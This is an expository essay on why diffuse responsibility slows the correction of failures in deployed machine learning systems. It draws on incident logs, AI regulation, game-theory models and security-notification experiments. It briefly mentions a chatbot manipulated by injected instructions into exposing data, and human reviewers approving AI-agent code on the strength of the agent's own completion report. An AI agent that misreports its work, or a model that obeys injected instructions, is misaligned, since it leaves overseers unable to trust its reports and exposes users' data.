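# How diffuse responsibility slows error correction in deployed machine learning systems

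## How a failure report becomes a fix, and who can own each step

When a deployed machine learning system makes a mistake, such as misranking a job applicant or matching the wrong face for the police, somebody has to notice it, stop the harm and remove the cause. It can be hard to say who. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) divides the supply chain of generative AI into eight stages, including data collection, training, fine-tuning and deployment, and a different firm can run each one.

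The owner of a failure is the person, team or organisation that others expect to fix it and that is able to. Responsibility is diffuse when nobody is expected to fix the failure, when several parties are, or when the party expected to fix it lacks the power to do so. The developer builds a model or system, and the deployer uses it on or for other people. Parties that supply a component are upstream, and parties that build it into what users receive are downstream.

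If diffuse responsibility slows repair, the delay has to sit somewhere between the first report and the last updated user.

### From report to fix

The path from failure report to fix is shortest when the failure is obvious and one company controls every part of the system. On 10 January 2026, requests to one of Anthropic's Claude models began failing at an unusual rate. *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026), the company's public log, shows that Anthropic began investigating at 14:33 UTC, identified the cause at 15:00 and applied a fix at 15:16. It then monitored the fix for 25 minutes and closed the incident at 15:41, 68 minutes after the investigation began.

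Someone must first notice the failure. A wrong but fluent answer sets off no alarm, so this is often the person who received it, who may not know that a model was involved. The report then goes to whoever handles complaints, usually the deployer. The next step is triage, which means deciding how serious the failure is and who should handle it. If the report goes to the wrong place, it is reassigned to another team or company, and cloud operators have measured the effects of such reassignment. Full diagnosis can start once the report reaches someone with the necessary access.

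Two different steps can follow, and people tend to call both "the fix". Mitigation stops the harm for now, for example by switching a feature off or going back to an earlier version. Correction removes the cause for everyone affected. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations*, written for engineers who run online services, recommends judging a team by its "time to mitigate", the time from report or detection to the end of the harm. A team that can roll back to last week's version can help people before it understands the problem, whereas a team whose only remedies are specific to the problem must understand it first.

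The fix then has to reach users. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers. According to *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* (FAUN.dev), Anthropic fixed one of them, a routing error, on 4 September, but did not finish deploying the fix on Google's cloud platform until 16 September and on Amazon's until 18 September. The last step is to check that the fix worked. Anthropic's log of the same episode, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company monitored its mitigations from 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September, a day before the routing fix was complete on Amazon's platform.

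Each step has its own possible owners, and each of them tends to lack something.

| Step | Who can own it | What that party often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Operator (the staff who run the system day to day), deployer, affected people | A way to tell a fault from a one-off |
| Report | Affected people, deployer | An address upstream |
| Triage | Support staff at the deployer or developer | A map of who supplied which part |
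| Diagnosis | Data supplier, developer, integrator (the firm that assembles the product) | Records from the other parties' parts |
| Mitigation | Deployer, integrator, developer | Certainty that the harm justifies the disruption |
| Correction | Whoever controls the faulty part | Knowledge of how the part behaves in use |
| Delivery | Developer, cloud platform, integrator | Control over copies that others run |
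| Check | Deployer, developer, regulator | Access to results from before and after |

Several parties can usually stop a harm, but often only one can remove its cause. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) divides the response to security incidents in much this way. Deployers may need to disable an application or contain a compromised connection, while model providers can retrain models, roll them back or revoke access.

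The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division law for uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring. The Act's "provider" is roughly the developer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. After a serious incident, they must tell the provider first and then the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't comply with the Act, and to investigate the causes of a risk with the deployer that reported it.

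The design is sensible, but nobody has been able to test it. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, on 2 August 2028 for the Act's other high-risk group, which includes AI used as a safety component in regulated products.

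### Why one bad output can have several causes

When ordinary software fails, there is normally a line of code that does something its author did not intend, even if the bug is baffling and the program has many suppliers. Whoever maintains that line owns the failure. Machine learning failures often have no such line, and so no obvious owner. A wrong output may come from the data, the model, the threshold above which a score triggers a decision, the interface, or someone using the system for a job it wasn't meant to do.

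*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examines a system that captions photographs using three components in sequence. A detector listed the objects it saw, a language model turned the list into candidate sentences, and a reranker picked the best one. The system captioned one picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though there was no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had written an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) uses the same caption to argue that the components have no clear boundaries of responsibility.

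Nushi and colleagues then tried to measure which component was worth fixing. Paid online workers corrected one component's output by hand, the system ran again with the corrected output, and other workers judged the new captions. Fixing the detector improved the system by 18%, the language model by 3% and the reranker by 27%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. The study also showed that a team can correctly fix its own component and still leave users worse off. In one picture, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After the list was corrected, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

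Those researchers could at least inspect all three components, but in hiring the parts often belong to different companies. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, argue that a résumé parser can show no bias when tested alone and still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. They also claim that no single party could audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong as a general rule, since cooperating parties could run the assembled system together, and the argument rests on a review of literature and law, with no test of a real pipeline. Their weaker claim, that no party sees enough by default, is hard to dispute. Language models add to the problem because each organisation in the chain can put its own standing instructions before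 the user's text, and *Position is Power* (2025) notes that the others will often be unaware of them.

Sometimes no component is at fault. A face matcher with a known error rate will produce some false matches while working as designed. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) observes that many experts would call misclassification a feature of machine learning, not a bug. Whoever triages the report must then decide whether there is a failure to own, and the answer may be a policy choice about the match threshold, which no engineer can settle.

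In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models full transcripts of tasks that one or more AI agents had failed, and asked them to identify the agent and step where each task first went wrong. Five commercial models named the right agent 57 to 82% of the time, depending on the model and the set of transcripts, but the right step only 25 to 52% of the time. This accuracy is useful for routing a failure report but less useful for fixing the failure, though newer models may well do better. Every transcript was complete and had a single labelled source of failure, which made the task easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises engineers to rule out faults in the testing apparatus before blaming the agent, to record any chain of causes, and to leave the cause unassigned when the trace is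 inconclusive.

Some failures of AI products, though, come from identifiable changes that someone can reverse or repair, rather than from something unexplained inside the model. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a changed default setting, a caching bug that kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning, and a line in its standing instructions that told it to be brief. Because these three problems affected different users on different dates, together they looked like one bad model.

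### Four forms of diffuse responsibility

Sometimes no rule, contract or habit makes anyone responsible for a failure. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes parties in a modular system taking responsibility only for the components they directly control. Nobody is then responsible for a failure that arises between components, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a failure may not appear until the finished system is in use. The law can leave a similar gap. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, found that the AI Act does not require the makers of most general-purpose models and the firms downstream of them to report serious incidents to each other.

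Several parties can also be responsible for the same failure. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has a framework that assigns an owner to every layer of a system. In the example from CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?*, a chatbot exposes data after an attacker slips it instructions. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness to such tricks, the platform provider for the infrastructure protections, the application developer for the guardrails, and the deployer for the rules on what data the chatbot could reach. CoSAI presents this as the solution to responses that stall because nobody has clear authority. The framework does settle who owns each control, but unless someone also decides who acts first, each of the four owners could reasonably wait for the other three, which is a version of what philosophers call the problem of many hands.

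A single named owner may lack the power or the knowledge to act. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, as Sharma and Molamohammadi describe it, puts every duty on the employer and none on the vendor, which may cite trade secrets and decline to take part in an audit. In *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, sees a similar risk that deployers of closed models do not have meaningful control over everything the model does with personal data. An owner who has the power to act may still lack the knowledge. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a company whose product calls someone else's model over the internet typically cannot see the model provider's logs.

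Companies bound by a contract can also dispute which of them is responsible. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider must help with documents and technical access. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Each company's obligations can therefore depend on that specification and on what counts as "substantial". Schnurr adds that the Act's article on serious incidents doesn't require suppliers to cooperate in an investigation, so any such duty depends on the written agreement between supplier and provider. The two companies may not read that agreement until an incident is under way.

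A fix can also be slow because the owner is clear but unwilling, which none of these describes. Such an owner knows it is responsible for the failure and could fix it, but denies it, gives it low priority or disagrees that it is a failure. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) draw on crisis communication theory in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* to argue that denial protects a reputation but delays the actions that would reduce harm. The Claude Code case is a mild example. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March to cut long waits. When users complained, it first made the setting easier to find, then reversed the change on 7 April, 34 days after making it. Pressure from customers shortened the delay, which a chart of responsibilities would not have done. In other cases it might take a regulator or a court. Studies that count every slow fix as an ownership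 problem will blame diffuse responsibility for delays caused by reluctance.

### What a timeline can and cannot tell

In this invented example, finding the right owner takes 12 of the 22 days between a complaint and the full rollout of a fix. On day 0, an applicant complains to an employer that its screening tool rejected a good application. The employer asks the vendor, which suspects first the employer's settings and then its own ranking model. On day 12, the report reaches the right owner, a third firm that supplies the résumé parser. That firm finds on day 15 that its parser skips the second column of two-column résumés. It has a fix on day 17, and every employer runs the new version by day 22.

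Unclear ownership accounts for at most the first 12 of those 22 days, since ruling out the settings and the ranking model was partly diagnostic work. The other ten days were spent on diagnosis, repair and delivery, and would have been needed even if the complaint had gone straight to the parser firm. If the employer had stopped automatic rejections on day 1, the time to mitigate would have been one day, though the correction would still have been three weeks away.

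Real records are seldom this clean, and three problems affect nearly all of them.

Hard failures are reassigned more often. Suppose easy faults take two days to fix and are never reassigned, while obscure ones take twenty days and are reassigned twice. Reassigned reports will then take ten times as long to fix, even if reassignment adds no delay. Anthropic's caching bug is an example of an obscure fault. It got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and two unrelated internal changes hid it from staff. Finding the cause took over a week, even though the company owned every part involved. A fair comparison would use faults of similar difficulty, or measure separately the time before the report reaches the right owner.

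An average time to fix covers only the reports that ended in a fix, so it leaves out unfixed failures, and failures that nobody owns are the most likely to go unfixed. If three unowned reports stay open forever and a fourth is fixed in ten days, the average for unowned reports is ten days. The share of reports still open after a set period is less misleading. Public accounts of fixes can mislead in a similar way, and Popchanovska and colleagues warn that a response in the press may be only an announcement.

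The start date is often unknown as well. Anthropic could date its three faults to 4 March, 26 March and 16 April only after tracing them. It had begun investigating complaints in early March, when they were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. The caching bug was fixed 15 days after it shipped, but a count from those first complaints would have started weeks before the bug existed.

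## What theory predicts when several parties could act

Philosophy and game theory both bear on whether a failure stays unfixed longer when several parties could fix it. Philosophers have asked who is accountable for a harm that many people helped cause. Game theorists have studied who will take on a job that any member of a group could do, and have used models to quantify the delay.

### Many hands

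In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, he argued, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software and listed it with three other barriers to accountability: people call errors "bugs" and treat them as nobody's fault, they blame the computer as if it had chosen to do harm, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for the damage those products cause.

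In 2022, Nissenbaum and three co-authors revisited these barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. Her original analysis had found many hands at four levels: nobody in a company answers for every development decision, separate groups write separate modules, finished systems depend on other systems, and hardware faults can look like software faults. Machine learning adds more hands, because many people have already worked on the pre-trained model inside a product. If the model's maker never clearly stated its purpose, the maker and the user can each blame the other with some justification.

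The makers of a machine learning system also have better excuses, because the system can err while working as designed. If a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy misses a patient's tumour, its engineers can call the miss an unavoidable bug or, if somebody objects, point to the expected error rate. The 2022 paper points out that a developer could alternate between these answers indefinitely. A company can also blame users for misusing a product when it never made the proper use clear. The paper argues that this happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

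These barriers concern blame, which people can settle years after a harm, whereas a fix only needs somebody to act. An engineer can roll back a model without knowing whose mistake made it worse, and a court can find a firm liable for damage that nobody can repair. Still, each barrier could plausibly slow a fix. With many hands involved, finding the right party takes longer. The excuses about error give whoever does triage a reason to close the report. Ownership without liability reduces what a company loses while the harm continues, and that loss matters a great deal in the models below.

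### The volunteer's dilemma

*Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) describes drivers who pass a broken traffic light, each hoping that another will phone the authorities. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this kind of situation as a game. N parties learn of a failure. Any one of them can fix it at a cost c, and if at least one does, every party gains a benefit b, which is larger than c. They decide at the same time, without consulting each other. A failure report sent to five teams at once creates roughly this situation.

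Suppose every party abstains with the same probability, q. A party that acts gets b − c. A party that abstains gets b unless all N − 1 others abstain too, so on average it gets b(1 − q^(N−1)). Parties will only randomise if the two choices have the same expected value, which requires q^(N−1) = c/b. Each party therefore abstains with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and the probability that nobody acts is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

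If the burden of making a fix, c, is a fifth of its benefit to each party, b, a sole party always acts because b is larger than c. With two parties, the failure goes unfixed 4% of the time. This rises to 13% with five parties and 17% with ten, and approaches 20% as the group grows. Diekmann linked this outcome to the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists had described among bystanders. In the game, though, parties can fail to act without being confused or callous, because each correctly expects that another will probably act.

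The parties can also waste effort by duplicating work. With five parties, two or more make the same fix in 53% of cases. Each party gains b − c on average, the same as if it always made the fix itself, so the group gains nothing from having several parties who could share the burden.

The game has other stable outcomes, in which one particular party always acts and the rest never do. That party cannot gain by stopping, since nobody else would step in, and the others have no reason to start. The group's difficulty is settling which party it should be. Theory's best argument for naming an owner is that the announcement can work without any penalty or bonus, because it tells everyone whom to expect to act. A group can also settle the matter by rule. Goldlücke and Tröger, in *The multiple-volunteers principle*, study rules that give an unpleasant task to a volunteer if enough people volunteer,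 and otherwise to somebody who did not, so keeping quiet is no longer a safe way to avoid the work.

The game fits some steps in handling a machine learning failure better than others. Several parties can often mitigate a failure, but there may be only one that can correct it. Some corrections need several parties to act together, as with the photograph captioning system, where a better list of objects could produce a worse caption. The game also assumes that all parties learn of the task at the same time, as Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke explain, but in a supply chain the deployer usually learns of a failure first.

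### When each day of waiting has a cost

A team that ignores a failure today can still fix it tomorrow. Weesie (1994) showed in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that when the parties can observe each other, each decides how long to wait in the hope that another will act first. Economists call this situation a war of attrition.

Suppose that each party loses h per day until somebody fixes the failure, that the fix costs c, and that everyone knows both numbers. A sole party gains nothing by waiting, so it acts at once. With several parties, let each act at random at a rate of λ per day. A party that waits a short time dt loses h·dt, but saves c if one of the N − 1 others acts in that time, which happens with probability (N − 1)λ·dt. The party is indifferent when the loss equals the expected saving, so λ = h/((N − 1)c). Together the N parties act at a rate of Nλ,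 so the expected delay before the first one acts is 1/(Nλ), or (N − 1)c/(Nh). *The War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (2012) has the same pattern for a contest over ranked prizes, in which each player's first waiting time has a mean of N − 1 times the gap between two neighbouring prizes.

If c/h is ten days, meaning that a party loses as much from ten days of the failure as from fixing it, the expected delay is 0 days for one party, 5 for two, 8 for five and 9 for ten. The second party therefore adds more delay than the next eight combined. With five parties, one failure in ten lasts more than 18 days, over twice the average.

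In this formula, h is what each party loses per day, which may have little to do with what the harmed person loses. If a faulty screening tool rejects a job applicant, the applicant can lose a salary, while the tool's vendor loses almost nothing until a customer complains. If h were a tenth as large, every delay above would be ten times as long.

Delay can grow with the number of parties even if every party is willing to act. Suppose only one of N parties can fix the failure, they receive the report one at a time in random order, and each wrong party takes two days to rule itself out. On average, (N − 1)/2 wrong parties receive the report before the right one does, so the search takes an average of N − 1 days.

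| Candidate parties | Chance that nobody acts (c/b = 0.2) | Average delay from waiting (c/h = 10 days) | Average delay from searching (2 days per wrong party) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 days | 0 days |
| 2 | 4% | 5 days | 1 day |
| 5 | 13% | 8 days | 4 days |
| 10 | 17% | 9 days | 9 days |

With ten candidates, both explanations predict the same delay, even though every party is stalling in one and doing its best in the other.

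### When one party can act cheaply

So far, a fix has taken every party the same effort, and everyone has known this. In practice the effort differs, and a supplier that already has a suitable test may fix in an hour what would take a deployer a month. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, studied a war of attrition in which each party knows only how much effort it would need itself. A larger group is more likely to include a party that can act with little effort, and that party saves the least by waiting.

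As the group grows, the share of the fix's value that the parties lose to waiting approaches the lowest cost that any of them could have, measured as a share of the benefit. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023) restates this result. The loss disappears in a very large group only if the lowest possible cost is zero. If that cost is a fifth of the benefit, the group still loses about a fifth of the value.

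In one case that Li solves exactly, the expected loss does not depend on the number of parties. The fix costs every party the same, and its value to each is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a common maximum. If the cost is a fifth of that maximum, the expected loss is a fifth for one party, two parties or a thousand. A sole party fixes the failure at once four times in five, and otherwise never acts because the fix is worth less to it than it costs. A very large group almost always fixes the failure eventually, but the delay causes the same expected loss. Whether a single owner does better than a group therefore depends partly on how likely that owner is to find the fix worthwhile.

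Battaglini and Palfrey found in *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that when the parties' preferences differ and are private, welfare per party always rises as the group grows, although the chance that somebody acts can rise or fall. This measure leaves out people outside the group, such as someone misidentified by a face recognition system, who cares whether the error is fixed, however the parties split the cost. For such people, the chance and speed of a fix are better measures than the welfare of the firms that might supply it.

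Visible differences between parties reduce delay more reliably than having more parties does. In Li's model, a party acts sooner if the fix is worth more to it, if acting is easier for it, or if it is less patient. It also acts sooner if the others merely believe that it cares more, because they then wait longer and leave the job to it. A party with a high enough stake acts immediately. A failure that nobody is assigned to fix could therefore be fixed without delay, as long as everybody can see who has most to lose. In machine learning, however, someone often has to diagnose the failure before anyone knows who could fix it easily.

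Some people also prefer to be the one who acts. Bergstrom and colleagues gave $10 to every member of a small group except one, and let the others volunteer to give up $1 or $4 so that this member would receive the rest of a $10 payment. Only the first volunteer had to pay. Between 15% and 36% of subjects, depending on the cost and on whether donors got public recognition, acted as if they preferred to be the one who gave. If 15% of parties had this preference, a group of two would contain at least one such party 28% of the time, and a group of ten 80% of the time. I expect this preference to matter more among engineers in one company than between firms with lawyers.

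### Approvals that nobody understands

A person can be named as the owner of a decision without being able to evaluate it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, consider software that AI agents write and humans approve. They define a responsibility vacuum as a state in which a decision has gone ahead although nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. Agents generate decisions at a rate G, and a reviewer can properly check them at a rate H. For example, a reviewer who needs half an hour to understand a change can check 16 in an eight-hour day. If the agents produce 160, the reviewer has three minutes for each.

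Romanchuk and Bondar argue that review stops working as a check once agents produce changes at more than some multiple of the rate at which people can review them. Reviewers then approve a change after seeing only that the automated tests passed. Adding more tests makes this worse, they say, because a passed test is quicker to read than the code. If something later breaks, the reviewer can point to the tests, but those may rest only on the agent's own report that it had finished. Whoever has to repair the failure must then work with code that no one has understood.

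The argument assumes that decisions can outpace any fixed capacity to review them, that a human must formally approve each one, that nobody is responsible for them in batches, that the organisation favours speed over depth, and that authority applies to individual decisions. Under these conditions, the conclusion is close to true by definition, since enough decisions will exceed any fixed review capacity. It doesn't establish whether any real company has reached this point. Romanchuk and Bondar offer only schematic examples, give no value for the threshold, and hold that their claim needs no empirical validation. They also assert that review collapses suddenly, but their derivation doesn't rule out a gradual decline.

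The assumption that H is nearly fixed seems the weakest. If an AI reviewer can explain a change and its likely failures in a minute, H may grow along with G. Romanchuk and Bondar would answer that better tools only move the threshold, and that a reviewer who relies on a summary has not understood the change. That answer depends on how much understanding responsibility requires, which they treat as a normative question and do not measure. The condition about batches is easier to remove, because an organisation can make somebody answerable for a week's changes as a whole. The paper lists this as one solution, along with slowing the agents down or accepting liability for what an autonomous system does.

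They limit their claim to decisions that are irreversible or where a mistake would have serious consequences, which they say include merging and deploying code. But teams can often roll back a deployment without understanding it. So if the vacuum is real, it should lengthen diagnosis and correction much more than mitigation.

### Predictions that data could refute

If delays arise because parties wait for each other to act, the largest increase should come between one candidate owner and two. If they arise because it takes time to find the right party, delay should keep rising with each additional candidate. Comparing equally difficult failures with one, two, five and ten candidates could distinguish these explanations. If delay did not change with the number of candidates, that would be evidence against both.

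Naming an owner should shorten the time parties spend waiting for one another to act, even when it changes nobody's costs, powers or penalties. It should shorten the search for the right party only if it names the right one. If organisations that name an owner for every component fix failures no faster than similar organisations that don't, neither waiting nor searching explains much of their delay.

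Incentives should also matter more when ownership is shared. Press coverage that raises every party's daily loss should shorten the delay when several parties could act, but it can do little when a willing sole owner would act at once anyway. The daily chance of a fix stays constant if the parties know each other's costs. In Li's model with private values, it falls over time because the parties still waiting are increasingly likely to be ones that will never act. The daily chance is a weaker test than the response to incentives, because it would also fall if teams fixed the easy faults first.

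Some failures would be corrected just as slowly under a single owner, such as those that cost the owner too little to justify a fix. If a year of harm costs the owner as much as the fix, and the owner plans to replace the product in six months, it will do nothing. The experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues found a similar effect on a small scale. When only one person could help, 17% to 21% refused if helping cost $1, and 40% to 42% refused if it cost $4.

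Assigning a failure to an owner who lacks the access to fix it could be worse than assigning it to nobody, because the parties who could fix it then have a reason to wait for that owner. This prediction would be wrong if records showed that failures assigned to such owners were fixed as quickly as comparable failures with no owner.

Correction can also be slow because a willing and able owner is overloaded. If 30 reports arrive each day and the owner can handle 20, the backlog grows by ten a day, and after 30 days a new report waits 15 days. Adding staff should shorten that delay, but reassigning responsibility among the same staff should not.

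## Experiments and interviews on who is told and who acts

The idea of diffusion of responsibility, which Diekmann linked to his game, goes back to a laboratory experiment with a staged emergency. Security researchers have since run much larger experiments, in which they find thousands of flawed computer systems and vary who is told about the flaws. Interviews with people who receive such reports help explain why most of those flaws stay unfixed.

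### Bystanders to an emergency

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students at New York University sit alone in small rooms and discuss personal problems over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and in one, the speaker seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Some participants believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four other students could hear it too. Participants could not find out what anyone else was doing.

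Of the 13 students who thought they were the only witness, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, about two minutes in. Of the 26 who thought there was one other witness, 62% did, and of the 13 who thought there were four others, 31% did. The average response time rose from 52 seconds in the first group to 93 in the second and 166 in the third.

The victim, though, needs only one person to respond. If witnesses decide independently, these rates give the victim an 85% chance of help by that point with one witness, 85% with two and 84% with five. The chance hardly changes with group size, whereas the volunteer's dilemma predicts that it falls as the group grows. However, witnesses in larger groups took longer to respond. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had responded, compared with none of the students who believed that four others were listening.

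The experimenters waited six minutes, but every student who responded did so within the first three. All of the lone witnesses went for help, compared with 62% of those in the largest group. Those who did not go often had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided, rather than having decided not to help.

In a small variation of the experiment, five students believed that the other witness was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital emergency ward. All five responded, in 60 seconds on average. The result showed no sign of the effect expected in theory, which is that people leave a task to whoever is visibly best placed to do it.

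The effect is not universal. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues found it weaker in dangerous emergencies. In 2020, Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security camera footage of street conflicts in three countries and found that somebody stepped in about nine times in ten, and more often when more people were present. The murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which prompted the research, did not happen as newspapers reported it, according to *Bystander Apathy*.

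Unlike people in a street, the students could not see whether anyone else was helping. Engineers who share a ticket that shows who has claimed it are more like the people in the street. A customer who complains to a software vendor is more like the students, because they cannot tell whether others have already complained.

### Telling the operator or an intermediary

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, looked for the best way to reach the people who run vulnerable systems. They scanned the internet for three problems: industrial control equipment that anyone could connect to, machines with firewall gaps under IPv6, the newer internet protocol, and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. For each problem, they randomly assigned the contacts responsible for the affected machines (between 2,563 and 5,960 contacts) to different treatments.

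The researchers emailed some contacts at the abuse-complaint addresses listed in public network registers. For others, they wrote to the national computer emergency response team, an official body that passes on such warnings, or asked the American team, US-CERT, to pass the warnings on. A control group received no warning. The firewall problem had no true control group because the researchers felt obliged to warn everyone before a related study came out, so they used the weeks before the emails as the comparison.

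Two days after the emails about firewalls, 9.8% of the contacts who had received a detailed message had fixed at least one machine. The share was 3.1% when the researchers told the national teams and 1.4% when they relied on US-CERT. For industrial equipment, the shares were 6.8%, 1.7% and 1.0%, in the same order. After two weeks, the fix rate for the detailed message was 2.4 times the control group's rate for firewalls and three times for industrial equipment. Notifying US-CERT worked no better than notifying nobody. Li and colleagues suspect that it never forwarded the reports, and one national team confirmed that it had received nothing. None of the messages helped with the traffic-flooding servers, whose operators had ignored earlier campaigns.

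Even the best treatment led at most 18% of contacts to fix anything. By the fifth day, contacts were fixing firewalls no faster than the comparison group, and a second email a month later had no effect on any of the three problems. Like the students, operators acted early or not at all. Many of those who acted fixed only some of their machines, perhaps because they lacked permission to change the rest.

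In another 2016 experiment, *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues randomly split 44,790 vulnerable websites into five equal groups. Of these, 43,865 ran versions of the publishing software WordPress for which an update already existed. The other 925 were popular sites with flaws of their own that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported. The researchers sent one report and two reminders, and counted the fixed sites after about a month.

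| Recipient of the report | WordPress sites fixed | Sites with their own flaw fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard addresses at the site, such as "webmaster" | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Registered contact for the web address | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| Hosting provider | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Response teams and other coordinators | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody (control group) | 23.3% | 2.2% |

Among WordPress sites, the best group fixed 13.8% more than the control group in relative terms, a difference of only three percentage points. The paper's *Errata Slip* gives the 13.8% figure, correcting the 15.4% in the original. Many owners in the control group had updated WordPress as a matter of routine.

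The sites with their own flaws are more comparable to machine learning systems, because somebody had to develop each fix. For these sites, a report to almost any recipient made a large difference. The ranking of recipients is less certain, because only 16 to 31 sites per group were fixed. Nine of those fixes also came on a single day, 8 February, when an outside company repaired a script that all nine sites used. The sites' administrators didn't control the script, but a report from one of them to the company would have been enough to get it fixed for all nine.

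Recipients opened only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports (5.8%), so most reports failed before any owner could decide whether to act. Once someone had opened a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that no more than 40% of the contacts who visited their explanatory website fixed the problem. Much of the failure therefore came from not reaching the right person, but most of those who evidently read about the flaw still didn't fix it.

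Intermediaries were easy to reach but often did nothing. The five companies hosting the most affected sites, 2,082 in total, opened none of the reports. Of the 20 national response teams, 18 reacted to the email, but ten of these opened no reports, and Stock and colleagues think these ten probably forwarded nothing. Intermediaries that did help seem to have added a short delay. Within a day of somebody first opening a report, 15% of the WordPress sites in the coordinators' group had a fix, compared with 21% to 22% in the groups that the researchers contacted directly. The coordinators had probably opened the reports themselves to check them before passing them on.

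Reports could also get lost inside an organisation. Among the popular sites, fewer than 20% of the reports that registered contacts opened led to a fix, compared with 30% to 40% for the other recipients. Stock and colleagues suggest that the person who registers a large company's web address may have little contact with its engineers.

### Telling the customer instead

The party that can fix a flaw may have little reason to do so when the flaw harms someone else who cannot fix it. Cetin, Gañán and colleagues (2017) tested which of the two to notify in *Make Notifications Great Again*. They studied nameservers, the machines that direct a browser to the site at a web address. Some had a setting that let anyone on the internet change their records, so an attacker could redirect a bank's visitors or intercept its email. The server's operator controls the setting, but the harm falls mainly on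 the operator's customers, who own the web addresses.

The researchers randomly divided the servers' operators into two sets. They emailed operators in one set directly. For the other set, they emailed the operators' customers, who might then press the operator for a fix. Each set had its own control group. After 19 days, about 16% of the operators emailed directly had fixed the problem, compared with 11% of those whose customers were emailed and 5% of the controls. The researchers then contacted the companies that connect the servers to the internet. After 13 days, the problem had been fixed in 6% to 8% of cases, compared with 2% in the control group.

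These figures leave out everyone whose email never arrived. Direct messages reached only 527 of 1,326 operators, whereas messages to customers got through in 672 of 902 cases. If the operators in the remaining cases fixed their servers at the same rate as the controls, about 9.5% of all operators made the fix whichever party was told, because messages to operators were more likely to lead to a fix when they arrived but arrived much less often.

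Cetin and colleagues could not say why the customers' stronger interest didn't produce more fixes. Customers may have cared less than expected, or the extra step of contacting the operator may have cancelled out the benefit. The team also gave some recipients a link to a website that safely demonstrated the attack on their own server. The link made no measurable difference to the fix rate, mainly because few people clicked on it.

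*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) notes that finding reliable contacts for thousands of systems remains a problem. Notifications work better when the sender already has a working channel to the owner. Cetin and colleagues cite a study of 761,935 hacked websites in which messages sent through Google's tool for site administrators raised the likelihood of a clean-up by more than 50% and shortened infections by 62%.

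### Cutting off the owner

An internet provider can contact its customers directly and impose consequences on those who ignore its warnings. In late 2017, a European provider with about two million broadband customers was warning those whose devices attackers could use to flood other people's systems with traffic. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) followed 1,688 of these customers in *Tell Me You Fixed It*.

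The provider put some customers with vulnerable devices in quarantine, where almost every web page they tried to open led to an explanation of the problem and how to fix it. The quarantine held at most 100 customers at a time, and more urgent cases took many of the places. When it was full, the provider only sent an email, and when its staff had no more time, it did nothing. Since the list of vulnerable devices arrived in random order and staff acted on it one day a week, who got which treatment was largely random.

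The researchers checked whether each device still showed up as vulnerable in January 2018. The problem was gone for 87% of the quarantined customers, 76% of those who got only an email, and more than half of those the provider had not notified.

The last figure shows that this measure overcounts fixes. Many vulnerable devices came and went, and one that its owner had switched off for the month would count as fixed. The difference between the groups matters more. Quarantine added about 11 percentage points to the effect of an email. The method cannot show whether quarantined customers acted sooner.

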